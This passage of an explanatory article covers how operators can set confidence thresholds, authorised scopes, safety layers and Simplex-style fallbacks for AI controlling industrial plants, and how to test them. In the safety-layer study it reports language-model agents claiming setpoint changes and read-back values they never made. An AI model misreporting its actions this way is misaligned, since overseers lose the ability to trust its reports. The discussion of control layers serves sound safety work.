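The entries are expected costs. At even odds, asking has the lowest expected cost when there is time, but three times the expected cost of stopping the pump when there isn't. The threshold therefore depends on how quickly people respond as well as on the AI. If the engineer on call takes longer to answer at night, the AI should act alone at a lower confidence then. With these figures, asking is never worthwhile once D reaches 395, and the threshold returns to 0.2.

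Medicine has used a similar rule for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives a doctor two thresholds for the probability of a disease. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treats without further tests if it is above the upper one, and orders a test, which has its own risks, if it is in between. Horvitz applied the same reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* to a program that read a user's email and could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting, or open the calendar unasked. A bad guess wasted a few seconds of the user's time. The same algebra applies to a plant, but the harm from a wrong decision is much harder to estimate.

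### An experiment with two water tanks

The closest published test of such a rule in an industrial setting uses an AI that defends the network. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) built a software replica of a small industrial network at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. It has two water tanks, a PLC for each, and three supervisory computers (two operator screens and an engineering workstation). The attacker starts in the business network and must find one of these computers, scan it, break in and study how it controls the tanks before tampering with a process.

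The defender can't see any of this directly. Every 30 seconds it receives six counts of data packets, such as the number passing between a PLC and the supervisory computers. It can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the machine and changes its address and login credentials, which locks the attacker out but can briefly interrupt operations.

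Le and Stadler ran the attacks for 40,000 of these periods, about 14 days, to measure how each of the attacker's actions changes the traffic. They estimated that measuring how traffic depends on the full state of the network would have taken about 100 million observations, so they settled for the attacker's current action alone. They gave the defender these costs:

| Condition or action | Cost |
|---|---|
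| Computer scanned by the attacker | 0.2 per period |
| Computer broken into | 1.5 per period |
| Computer studied for control of the tanks | 3.5 per period |
| Tank process corrupted | 10 per period |
| Resetting a computer | 2 |
| Resetting a tank process | 3 |

One tested defender uses a simple threshold rule. It keeps a running probability for each condition, multiplies each probability by the condition's cost, and resets a component when the total exceeds a threshold that depends on the reset cost. If the threshold equals the reset cost, the rule resets a tank process when 10 × p > 3, which means the probability of corruption, p, exceeds 0.3. The formula above gives the same result, since a needless reset costs 3, a needed one saves 10 − 3 = 7, and 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.3.

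The other defenders learned by trial and error in a simulator. The best, BF-PPO, keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network, updates them every period and chooses its action by how common each condition is among them. In simulation it consistently had lower costs than the threshold rule against all three types of attacker: one that took the shortest path to the tanks, one that explored first, and one that avoided recently reset machines. Its costs were also close to those of an idealised defender that could see everything. Two other learned strategies, one using raw packet counts from the last period and the other from the last four, did worse than BF-PPO, and Le and Stadler do not report that either beat the threshold rule.

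They then ran the learned strategies on the replica for 20 episodes of 100 periods against each attacker. BF-PPO did somewhat worse than in simulation but stayed close to the idealised defender. They reported no result for the threshold rule on the replica, so the evidence that it was beaten comes only from the simulator.

A likely reason for that defeat is that the rule compares a reset with the loss from a single period, while a corrupted process stays corrupted until the defender resets it. If a missed reset would go unnoticed for three periods, the loss is 30 and the threshold should be 0.1 instead of 0.3. For computers, a defender following the rule would not reset even when certain that the attacker had broken in, because the loss of 1.5 is less than the reset cost of 2. The defender would reset only if there was also more than a one in four chance that the attacker had learned how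 to control the tanks.

Le and Stadler acknowledge that actions in their model take effect at once and at fixed times, and that they did not study other networks or attacks. They also left out operational safety, the most important omission for a plant, which they plan to add together with a trial on an industrial testbed. The value of 3 for resetting a tank process represents a disruption, and a reset in the model is no more dangerous when the tank is nearly full. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, adds that BF-PPO updates its estimates using a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender wouldn't have. She argues that the running probabilities are the part other sites could copy, since an operator's console could display them without any learned strategy.

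### When waiting is cheaper than responding

The simple formula treats each decision as the only one, but an attack unfolds over time, and an AI that does nothing now can still act later. Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, analysed a system that is always in one of three states: normal, under attack or failed. The analysis found that even a defender that always knows the state can do better by ignoring attacks in progress and resetting the system only after a failure.

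For example, suppose an attack has a one-in-ten chance of beginning in each normal period and, if nobody responds, a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in each period under attack. Each period under attack costs 0.5, and a reset costs 10 and always works. Kreidl's formulas give an average cost of 0.91 per period for resetting as soon as an attack begins, but only 0.71 for waiting until it succeeds, because the defender resets about half as often. If resets fail half the time after a successful attack, and each failed attempt costs another 100, waiting costs 5.7 per period, while resetting early still costs 0.91.

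The case for an early response by the AI therefore depends heavily on whether the operator can undo the damage. In Kreidl's model, early resets become the only sensible policy as the penalty for failure grows without limit, unless recovery always works. A journal rejected the paper in 2010 because reviewers thought the model too simple to have much practical relevance. The model is too simple to supply a threshold, but it shows that correct detection alone doesn't justify a response.

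A threshold rule can still be optimal when decisions repeat. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proved this for a defender that can take a limited number of actions against a suspected intrusion. If the defender has only one action, an optimal strategy is to act once the probability of an intrusion passes a fixed value. If it has several, each action has its own threshold, and the thresholds rise as fewer actions remain. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) gives the same theorem. Similarly, a plant's controller might need more evidence to switch to a spare pump when only one is left than when there are three.

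### The same trade-off in safety systems

Engineers faced this choice long before AI, when they decided how many sensors must agree before a safety instrumented system shuts a process down. In one-out-of-two voting, either of two sensors can trigger the shutdown. In two-out-of-two voting, both must. The refining magazine PTQ (2024) gives simplified figures for sensors that each cause one false trip in a hundred years:

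| Sensors needed for a trip | False trips per year | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.02 | 0.00013 |
| Two out of two | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |

Compared with a single sensor, one-out-of-two voting doubles the false trips and nearly eliminates the missed ones, while two-out-of-two does the reverse. The better choice depends on what each error costs. If a real danger arises once in ten years, a false trip costs 100 and a missed one 400, then two-out-of-two voting costs about 0.8 a year and one-out-of-two about 2. If a missed trip costs 100,000, two-out-of-two costs 200 a year and one-out-of-two 3.3. Two-out-of-three voting produces fewer false trips and fewer missed trips than a single sensor. Moving an AI's threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, so reducing both takes better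 evidence.

A false trip can be dangerous as well as expensive. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of an airbag that inflates while the car is being driven. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, adds two indirect dangers: people can make mistakes during every restart, and operators who lose trust in a safety function may bypass it. IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires engineers to specify a maximum false-trip rate for each safety function, but Ye finds that they often neglect this and concentrate on missed trips. An operator could set the same kind of limit for each action an AI may take.

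Power grids have field data on both errors. Sticht's *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS* (2021) found that unnecessary trips were by far the most common error of protective relays. The most severe errors tend to be failures to trip. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers one region of the US grid, counted 133 wrong relay operations in 2024. The worst, with a severity score of 0.94 out of 1, was a failure to disconnect a generator during a fault, which could have damaged the generator. One would expect this pattern if the relays' designers considered a failure to trip more harmful than an unnecessary trip.

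### Can the costs be known and compared?

F and M must be in the same unit for the formula to work, which is hard to arrange when a needless pump stop costs a utility money and an overflow may injure a neighbour. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), error costs are usually unknown in practice.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the standards for the grid, has made one official attempt to compare the harm from missed and unnecessary trips. NERC's *Misoperations Impact Score* gives a failure to trip during a fault a factor of 1, and an unnecessary trip when there is no fault a factor of 0.333. If these factors represent the relative harm of each error, the threshold for tripping is 0.25. But the factor makes up only 40% of the final score. The rest depends on voltage, equipment and cause, according to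 the *Misoperation Severity Index* (2024) from WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid. For a 345-kilovolt line and an equipment fault, the full scores are about 0.57 for the unnecessary trip and 0.84 for the missed one, which raises the threshold to 0.41. NERC designed the score for tracking trends, so neither figure is wrong, but an operator who uses a severity scale to set a threshold will get a result that depends on the scale's design.

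A range usually reflects uncertainty about costs better than a single figure. If a needless stop costs 100 and the operator can say only that missing a necessary one costs between 200 and 800, the threshold without a reviewer lies between 0.11 and 0.33. The uncertainty affects the decision only when the AI's probability falls within that range, and the AI can then ask a reviewer. The method fails when someone assigns an infinite cost to a death. If only a missed action can kill, the threshold falls to zero and the AI acts on any suspicion. If both errors can kill, the formula is undefined. Operators forbid the AI to take some such actions at any confidence.

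### Does p have to be exact?

The formula assumes that p is calibrated, but p doesn't need to be equally accurate everywhere. Under Chow's rule (1970), a classifier abstains when its best guess is too uncertain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold the probability falls on. With a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

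Small errors in the AI's reported probability also do little harm near the threshold. Suppose the AI reports 0.75 when the true probability is 0.70, and the threshold for acting alone is 0.71. It stops the pump when it should have asked, which gives an expected loss of 30 instead of 29.

Large errors matter more, and a change in the base rate can cause them. For example, a score might be calibrated on test data in which 12% of cases were attacks, then used on a network where 0.1% are. Elkan's formula for converting the probabilities turns a score of 0.9 into about 0.06. With the costs of the pump example and D at 40, acting on the uncorrected score would have an expected cost of 94, compared with 3.5 for asking. If a model's scores are poor probabilities but rank cases correctly, Elkan advises finding a cut-off by experiment.

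An action that may fail also needs a higher threshold. If a valve sometimes jams, stopping the pump might prevent the overflow only 80% of the time. Stopping it when the danger is real then saves 300 on average instead of 400, and the threshold without a reviewer rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

### What if the reviewer is wrong?

The earlier thresholds for asking apply to a reviewer who never errs. If the reviewer instead rejects one needed action in ten and approves one needless action in ten, the expected cost of asking, with D at 40, rises from 1 + 40p to 11 + 66p. The threshold for acting alone then drops from 0.71 to 0.54, and the one for asking rises from 0.003 to 0.03, so the reviewer is worth consulting over a narrower range of confidence.

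The burden of a review isn't fixed either. At a threshold of 0.003, the AI would ask about dangers that are real only three times in a thousand. Each question takes little effort to answer, but a reviewer who has answered "no" three hundred times in a row may stop checking properly. The operator would then need to raise r, or the assumed error rate, and recalculate. How reliable reviewers are in practice is an empirical question that other research addresses.

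### Do the errors occur one at a time?

Adding up expected costs makes sense if mistakes are independent, but safety engineers know that they often aren't. Ye's formulas include a common-cause share, the fraction of failures that affect all the sensors at once, for example because the same technician miscalibrated them. If that share is 10%, common causes alone produce 0.001 false trips a year in a two-out-of-two arrangement, ten times the figure in the table above. The chance that a one-out-of-two arrangement fails when needed also rises to at least 0.001, nearly eight times the table's figure.

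An AI that controls many sites can make the same mistake at all of them at once. If a utility runs the same model at ten tanks and a bad software update makes it treat every level sensor as faulty, all ten pumps may stop in the same minute. One idle pump costs 100 because neighbouring tanks can make up the supply, but ten idle pumps could cost far more than 1,000 because no neighbouring tanks are left to do so.

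The power grid has already had such a failure without AI. Sticht recounts that on 9 November 1965, a relay with a faulty setting disconnected one 230-kilovolt line. Several heavily loaded lines then failed, and about 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States lost power. The same false trip might have gone unnoticed on a lightly loaded grid.

Some engineers have therefore proposed changing the rule with the state of the grid. *Implementation of a Security-Dependability Adaptive Voting Scheme* (Quint, Badayos and Mazur, 2012) describes a scheme in which software uses live measurements to classify the grid as safe or stressed. Relays trip in the normal way when the grid is safe but vote when it is stressed, which makes false trips less likely and missed trips more likely. In the formula, F rises with the load on the grid, and so does the threshold. An operator can apply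 the same idea to an AI by raising its threshold for each recent action, or by limiting how many sites it may change before a person reviews the changes.

### Why one threshold for a whole site fails

A supplier may offer a single slider for the whole site, for example "act automatically above 90% confidence". The costs of the actions behind that slider can differ by a factor of a hundred. Here are invented costs for the tank, again with a review cost of 1:

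| Action | F | M | D | Ask above | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the setpoint before a hot evening | 5 | 20 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Block a suspicious office computer | 30 | 400 | 200 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| Switch the PLC to the second level sensor | 60 | 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Stop the pump, hours before an overflow | 100 | 400 | 40 | 0.003 | 0.71 |
| Stop the pump, just before an overflow | 100 | 400 | 300 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

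No single threshold suits all five rows. With a site-wide threshold of 0.71, an AI that estimated a 50% chance of an intruder would ask before blocking the computer. Asking would have an expected cost of 101, compared with 15 for blocking it at once. With a threshold of 0.25, the AI would switch sensors without asking at a probability of 0.3. Switching would have an expected cost of 42, compared with 2.5 for asking.

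The blocking threshold is low because an intruder can do damage in minutes and an office worker can manage without a computer for an hour. If the suspicious machine is the operators' only view of the tank, the loss from a needless block might be 300 instead of 30, and the threshold rises to 0.60. A class of action therefore has to specify the asset and the type of action, and often the state of the plant. Elkan makes the same point with card payments, where wrongly refusing a payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance and approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount. With his figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 40%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%.

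Separate thresholds also have a statistical justification. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found Chow's rule does poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. For example, an AI that handles stuck sensors every month may be well calibrated on them but badly overconfident about intruders, which it has encountered only in tests.

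To set the thresholds, an operator can start by listing every action the AI is technically able to take and grouping those with similar consequences. The people who would deal with the mistakes, such as control room staff and maintenance engineers, then estimate a range for F, M and D in each group. The operator calculates a threshold from each end of the ranges. If needless actions are the main worry, the higher threshold is the cautious choice. If needless and missed actions are both serious and the two thresholds are far apart, the AI should ask a person whenever its confidence falls between them and there is time for an answer.

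Sometimes a milder action is better. When Horvitz's program couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing a day. An AI that is only 30% sure that a sensor is stuck could run the pump at half speed, if the pump allows it. This does little harm if the sensor is working, and if the sensor is stuck, it gives someone hours to check.

More classes fit the costs more closely, but they leave fewer past cases in each class for checking the scores and more numbers that someone could enter wrongly. Grid operators already face the second problem. In WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), 4.55% of protection operations in the western grid were wrong, the lowest rate in five years. Incorrect settings caused 41% of the errors, more than any other category, and the number of errors from incorrect settings had risen by 60% in a year. WECC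 suggests that new digital relays with unfamiliar configuration procedures and the loss of experienced staff may be partly responsible.

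## Limits that apply whatever the confidence

A threshold offers no protection when the AI is confidently wrong. If the tank's AI gives a mistaken judgement a score of 0.99, every threshold below 0.99 lets the action through. A stuck sensor, an unfamiliar storm or an attacker can cause such an error. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes input changes too small for a person to notice that make a neural network give a wrong answer with very high confidence.

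An AI that acts a thousand times a year, always with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.99, will be wrong about ten times, and a confidence threshold doesn't limit how much damage each mistake can do. Operators therefore also need limits that apply regardless of the confidence score.

### Authorised scope

The AI may act only within its authorised scope, which is a written list of permitted assets, times and actions. At the tank, the scope might allow the AI to move the setpoint between 3.5 and 4.6 metres except during maintenance, and forbid any change to the control logic.

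Regulators of self-driving cars use a similar idea, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapted it to AI that defends computer networks. They define the scope as

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

where A is the classes of asset, T the time windows, D the levels of data sensitivity and P the possible responses, such as raising an alert or isolating a machine. The product on the right contains every combination of the four, and the scope is the subset that the operator permits. Four separate lists would be cruder. If one list allowed the engineering workstation and another allowed isolation, the AI could isolate the workstation at any permitted time. With combinations, the operator can allow isolation at night and only alerts while engineers are working on it.

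Kang and colleagues give an example for a company's security team:

| Dimension | The AI may act alone | The AI may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test machines, isolated accounts | Production access roles, customer-facing services |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal, low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
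| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation |

In a plant, the state of the process would probably be a more useful dimension than data sensitivity, because losing the operators' screen is worse when the tank is nearly full.

An additional rule can temporarily widen the AI's scope. For example, a severe sign of ransomware and a recent check of the system's integrity might allow the AI to isolate a production machine. This can bring back the original problem if the AI itself judges the severity, because a confident mistake would then widen the AI's scope. Operators who want such a rule should make it depend on something the AI can't produce, such as a duty manager declaring an incident.

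The framework also has four control states, which determine how much the AI may do within its scope:

- **Advisory (s₀):** the AI proposes an action and a person approves it.
- **Reversible automated (s₁):** the AI acts alone if the operator can undo the action within a set time, as with quarantining one machine.
- **High-impact automated (s₂):** the AI carries out serious actions that people have authorised in advance, and a person must review them afterwards.
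- **Halt (s₃):** the AI is suspended and keeps only minimal authority.

Alarms, human overrides and failed update checks can move the AI from one state to another. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the AI recommends containment instead of carrying it out automatically. Operators must have at least two independent ways to halt the AI.

Kang and colleagues applied the framework to two invented incidents, including one in which an AI mistakes an approved file migration for ransomware, but did not measure its effects in a working security team. The framework is useful for writing down a scope, but there is no evidence yet of how much harm it prevents.

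### A safety layer on a live plant

A written scope has no effect until something enforces it. A safety layer can do this, using fixed code between the AI and the plant to refuse commands outside set limits. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the basic rule for an AI that adjusts a factory's network defences. If the AI's chosen action passes every check, the system carries it out. Otherwise, it carries out a designated safe action, such as leaving the defences as they are. The layer blocks unsafe actions, which penalties during training only make less likely.

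The layer can check only precisely defined actions. Ghanem accepts "increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" but not "block suspicious traffic", unless the definition adds the protocol, the machines, the duration and who approves it. His design also lets checks use the AI's own estimate of the state of the network, and such a check is only as good as that estimate.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested a safety layer on working equipment. Their plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research supplies very dry air to a test chamber. It consists of commercial machines under a PLC, and several research groups use it daily. Language-model agents read the plant's data and requested setpoint changes, and the layer checked each request in this order:

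1. Is the setpoint on the list allowed for this run?
2. Is the new value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed something on the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the plant's rules for automated changes? These set absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits on change, and a waiting time between changes.

If the request passed, the layer wrote the value to the plant, read it back and recorded the command. It recorded refused commands too.

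The limits on change catch mistakes that the range check would miss or catch late. Suppose the tank's AI raises the setpoint by ten centimetres every hour. Each step looks harmless, but the pump stops only when the water is half a metre above the setpoint. If the setpoint began at four metres, the water would reach the rim after fifteen steps. A cumulative limit of 30 centimetres would stop the AI after three steps. The waiting time matters in slow processes, where an agent that sees no effect yet may change the setpoint again.

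In each live run, the agent had permission to change one setpoint. Joo and Kim told the agent its goal but not which setpoint it could use or what the limits were, so it had to learn these from refusals. In eight runs it had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C by changing a humidity setpoint. In the other six it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C by changing the temperature of the supply air, and a rise of 0.3 to 0.9 °C counted as success. Software prompted the agent every ten minutes and restored the original setpoint at the end of the run.

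The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs reached it within 15 to 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs did so within 57 to 65 minutes.

The other two runs began on weekdays, when earlier experiments had left the chamber warmer than its equilibrium, so they don't show whether the target could be reached. In one, the agent sent no command for more than three hours but reported five setpoint changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant. The other run ended after 41 minutes, apparently because the agent kept requesting changes after reaching the cumulative limit and the layer refused five requests in a row.

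The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the maximum step. Most of those fifteen were plausible, since eleven were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. An agent that knows more about a plant may therefore try to change more of its setpoints.

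An agent that knew its limits would probably have had fewer refusals. The runs tested only part of the layer. No person changed a setting during any of them, so the third check had nothing to detect, and no refusal came from the range check, the hourly limit or the waiting time. Every run used the layer, so the study can't show how much damage the refused commands would have done. No setpoint changed except through the layer, although in at least four of the 14 runs the agents reported changes they had not made.

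### The Simplex architecture

A layer that checks commands against fixed numbers can miss a command that is dangerous only in the plant's present condition, such as running the pump when the level is just below the rim rather than at three metres. The Simplex architecture takes the plant's condition into account. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way for factories to replace control software during operation, even if the new software had faults.

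A run time assurance system has three parts: an advanced controller, a simple controller and a decision module that chooses which of them controls the plant. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists AI, other complex software and human pilots as possible advanced controllers. The simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it.

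The decision module only has to determine whether the simple controller could still keep the plant safe after the AI's command, not whether the command is a good one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a rule under which the module rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows all others. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler backup, based on the older 747, can handle.

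*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines that range. A state is admissible if it meets all the safety constraints. It is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the plant in recoverable states from then on. Some admissible states are not recoverable, because physical processes take time to change direction.

Suppose a tank's level must stay between one and six metres, an AI runs the pump, and the PLC's usual program is the simple controller. The level rises fastest, at 50 centimetres an hour, when the pump is running and nobody is using water. If the decision module checks every ten minutes and the pump takes two minutes to stop, the water can rise ten centimetres before a switch takes effect. The module must therefore hand control to the PLC at 5.9 metres to keep the level within the six-metre limit.

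The lower limit depends on the time of day. Suppose the town uses 130 cubic metres an hour for four hours every evening, while the pump delivers 100. Even if the pump runs the whole time, the level falls by 60 centimetres. A tank at 1.5 metres before the evening peak is admissible but not recoverable, because it will drop to 0.9 metres whatever the PLC does. The module has to take over before the level falls below 1.6 metres.

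In operation, the sequence is:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out which states the plant could reach before the simple controller could take effect.
3. If all of those states are recoverable, the module passes the command to the plant.
4. If any is not, the simple controller takes over.
5. When the plant is safely back inside the recoverable region, the module may return control to the AI.

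The last step is a later addition. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional design, the simple controller never gives control back once it has taken over. That is safe, but a single false alarm permanently removes the AI from control. If the module switched control in both directions at the same level, the two controllers could alternate rapidly and destabilise the plant. A gap between the two levels prevents this. For example, the PLC could take over at 5.9 metres and the AI could resume at 5.5.

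Calculating the recoverable region is the difficult part, though arithmetic is enough for a tank. Nesti and colleagues derived the region for a balancing pendulum from its equations of motion. For a small rover, whose hazards are hard to put into equations, they used a safety envelope, which can set limits on speed and distance from obstacles. Methods that compute every state a system could reach become impractical when there are many variables, as in a chemical plant. Verifying the simple controller can also be difficult, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance verification. A computer network has no equations of motion, so an AI that defends one has to rely mainly on its scope and safety layer.

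The architecture also assumes that faults in the AI can't corrupt the simple controller or the decision module, and that both have accurate information about the plant's state. If the tank's only level sensor sticks at 3.4 metres, the decision module will calculate that the plant is recoverable while the tank overflows.

### Why the safety instrumented system must stay independent

A safety instrumented system needs its own sensor for the same reason. Suppose a control error lets the water rise dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred when needed. If the failures are independent, the tank overflows about once in a thousand years. But suppose both systems read the same sensor, which sticks at a low value once in fifty years. The pump then keeps running and the safety system doesn't detect the high water, so the tank overflows about once in fifty years.

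The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) required the ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system, unless engineers built the control system to the same standard. If a device's failure would both create a dangerous situation and disable the protection against it, the two systems could share that device only if an analysis found the overall risk acceptable. The standard also called for a manual shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the safety system's logic. After a shutdown, the process normally stays in its safe state until it is reset, so an AI with the power to reset it could restart a process it had just misjudged.

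The same edition requires designers to assume that ordinary controls not built to the safety standard reduce risk by a factor of less than ten, which means they prevent fewer than nine in ten dangerous events. This limit would normally apply to process-control AI and the software that checks its setpoints, however good their record.

Many plants have moved their control and safety systems closer together. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes a range from complete physical separation, through shared networks and engineering workstations, to control and safety programs in the same controller. If an AI can change control logic from a shared workstation, access settings may be all that keeps it out of the safety program. Separation also makes updates easier, because engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems. Retraining an AI would add to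 those changes.

ISA's *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation* describes the 2017 Triton attack as the first publicly known case of malware designed for safety instrumented systems, and notes that the attackers exploited weak boundaries between networks. An AI connected to the safety system would give an intruder another route to it.

Standards bodies are now working out when AI may be part of a safety function. According to a draft from BSI, the British standards body, the next edition of the general safety standard IEC 61508 will cover two classes of AI software, one of them subject to extra requirements. The 61508 Association expects that edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) also covers the arrangement described here, in which conventional safety functions protect equipment that an AI controls.

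### Google's data-centre cooling

Google combined several of these limits in an early and widely known case of AI control. From 2016, an AI recommended ways to save energy in cooling the company's data centres, and operators made the changes by hand. The operators found this too much work and asked whether the AI could make the changes directly. Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that it was doing so at several sites by August 2018.

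Every five minutes, the AI received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It estimated its confidence that each possible action was good and eliminated those with low confidence, however much energy they were predicted to save. Google did not publish the cut-off.

Even a high-confidence action had to satisfy safety constraints that the operators had written, and the local control system then checked it against its own constraints. If the AI violated a constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch to conventional rules at any time, and the system made the transition gradually to avoid sudden changes in cooling.

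Direct AI control has since spread to process plants, including ENEOS's distillation unit, K-water's treatment works and the Fadhili gas plant. However, the suppliers Yokogawa and Honeywell have published less about the limits on their agents than Google did in 2018. The list of permitted setpoints is more important for language-model agents, because those in Joo and Kim's plant could request any setpoint they had information about, whereas Google's system chose among cooling actions.

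### Do tight limits remove the benefit?

Limits do have drawbacks. Gamble and Gao write that Google deliberately kept its AI within a narrow range of operation and gave up some energy savings. In Joo and Kim's temperature runs, the permitted range would have allowed the chamber to warm by about 1 °C, but the cumulative limit reduced this to about 0.5 °C. That was enough to enter the target band but slightly less than the 0.6 °C the agent had been asked for. Limits can also block a needed action. For example, a defender that may never isolate the operators' screen can't remove an intruder who is using it.

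The available evidence suggests that an AI can keep much of its benefit under hard limits. Google's savings grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months, and the company still planned to widen the limits. These are Google's own figures, and they don't show what a less restricted AI would have saved. Ghanem simulated 1,000 attacks on a factory network under four defence strategies, all with the same hard limits. Attackers affected the physical process in 24.7% of attacks against fixed defences, 7.1% against defences that followed simple adaptive rules and 3.3% against the AI.

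Without dependable limits, a plant may not use the new technology. Sha and colleagues report that researchers had improved a process on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install the change. The technician who wrote the PLC programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production.

An operator can use the commands that the safety layer refuses to help estimate what a limit costs. Suppose the tank's AI would have raised the setpoint above its limit on ten evenings a year, saving 5 each time, in the same units as before. The limit then costs 50 a year. If an overflow costs 400, raising the limit is worthwhile only if it adds less than one overflow in eight years. The operator has to estimate that added risk from tests and knowledge of the plant, and without an estimate has no basis for raising the limit, however confident the AI is.

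## How to test a threshold before and after deployment

The threshold formula assumes that the AI is right as often as its confidence implies. An operator can check this in six stages, each closer to real operation than the last: replay of historical data, simulation, hardware-in-the-loop testing, shadow mode, action with approval, and autonomous action. The first three don't require a connection to the live plant.

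### From stored readings to live control

In a replay, engineers feed the AI old readings from the historian and record what it would have done. For the water tank, they can replay three years of data in an afternoon and learn how often ordinary sensor noise would have triggered a needless action. The test data should come from a later period than the training data. If engineers pick test hours at random, most will fall close to hours in the training data, and the AI will look better than it is.

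Replaying stored data can't show what effect an action would have had. If the AI would have stopped the pump at noon, the stored reading for one o'clock still comes from a tank with the pump running. Many data historians also drop small changes to save space, so a working sensor can look stuck in the stored data.

A simulated tank responds to the AI's commands, and engineers can let it overflow repeatedly without damage. The accuracy of the test depends on the model of the plant. In Le and Stadler's experiment, the best learned defender did somewhat worse on the replica network than in the simulator. An AI that learned in a simulator, as Yokogawa's agents at Fadhili did, may also have learned the simulator's errors, and a test in the same simulator won't reveal them.

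For a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real PLC to a simulated tank. A computer generates the current that the level sensor would have sent and reads the PLC's command to the pump. This exposes faults that a pure simulation misses, such as an AI that sends a setpoint of 460 centimetres to a controller that expects metres. Engineers can also safely unplug the AI's network cable and watch what the PLC does. The water is still simulated, though, and the plant's operators aren't involved.

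In shadow mode, the AI runs on live data and records its proposed actions, but the system carries none of them out. This is the first test on current sensors, demand and network faults. Operators shouldn't see the proposals, because they would act on some of them and change the outcomes the test measures. A technician later checks whether each proposal was right, ideally without knowing the AI's confidence score, and also reviews a sample of times when the AI proposed nothing.

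In shadow mode, the AI proposes actions but does not carry them out, so its earlier proposals don't affect the conditions it responds to later. If it proposes a lower setpoint for a tank's level at six o'clock, the tank it responds to at seven is fuller than it would have been with that change. A controller whose small mistakes compound can therefore look fine for months.

Action with approval produces real effects. Google went through a similar stage from 2016, when operators made the recommended cooling changes by hand. Results from this kind of testing measure the combined performance of the AI and the reviewer, since the reviewer removes some of the worst proposals. They also provide little evidence about decisions that have to take effect faster than a person can respond.

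The AI has to act alone to show how it performs without that filter, so it makes sense to give it very little authority at first. Joo and Kim let their agents change one setpoint per run, within fixed limits. For the tank, the first month might be limited to small setpoint changes on weekdays, when an engineer is on site.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the AI makes n proposals above its threshold, technicians check them all, and none turns out to be a false positive. If the true rate of false-positive actions were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

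(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An operator who wants to show that at most 1 action in 100 is wrong therefore needs about 300 cases without an error. For 1 in 10,000, the number is about 30,000. Every error found along the way makes the test longer:

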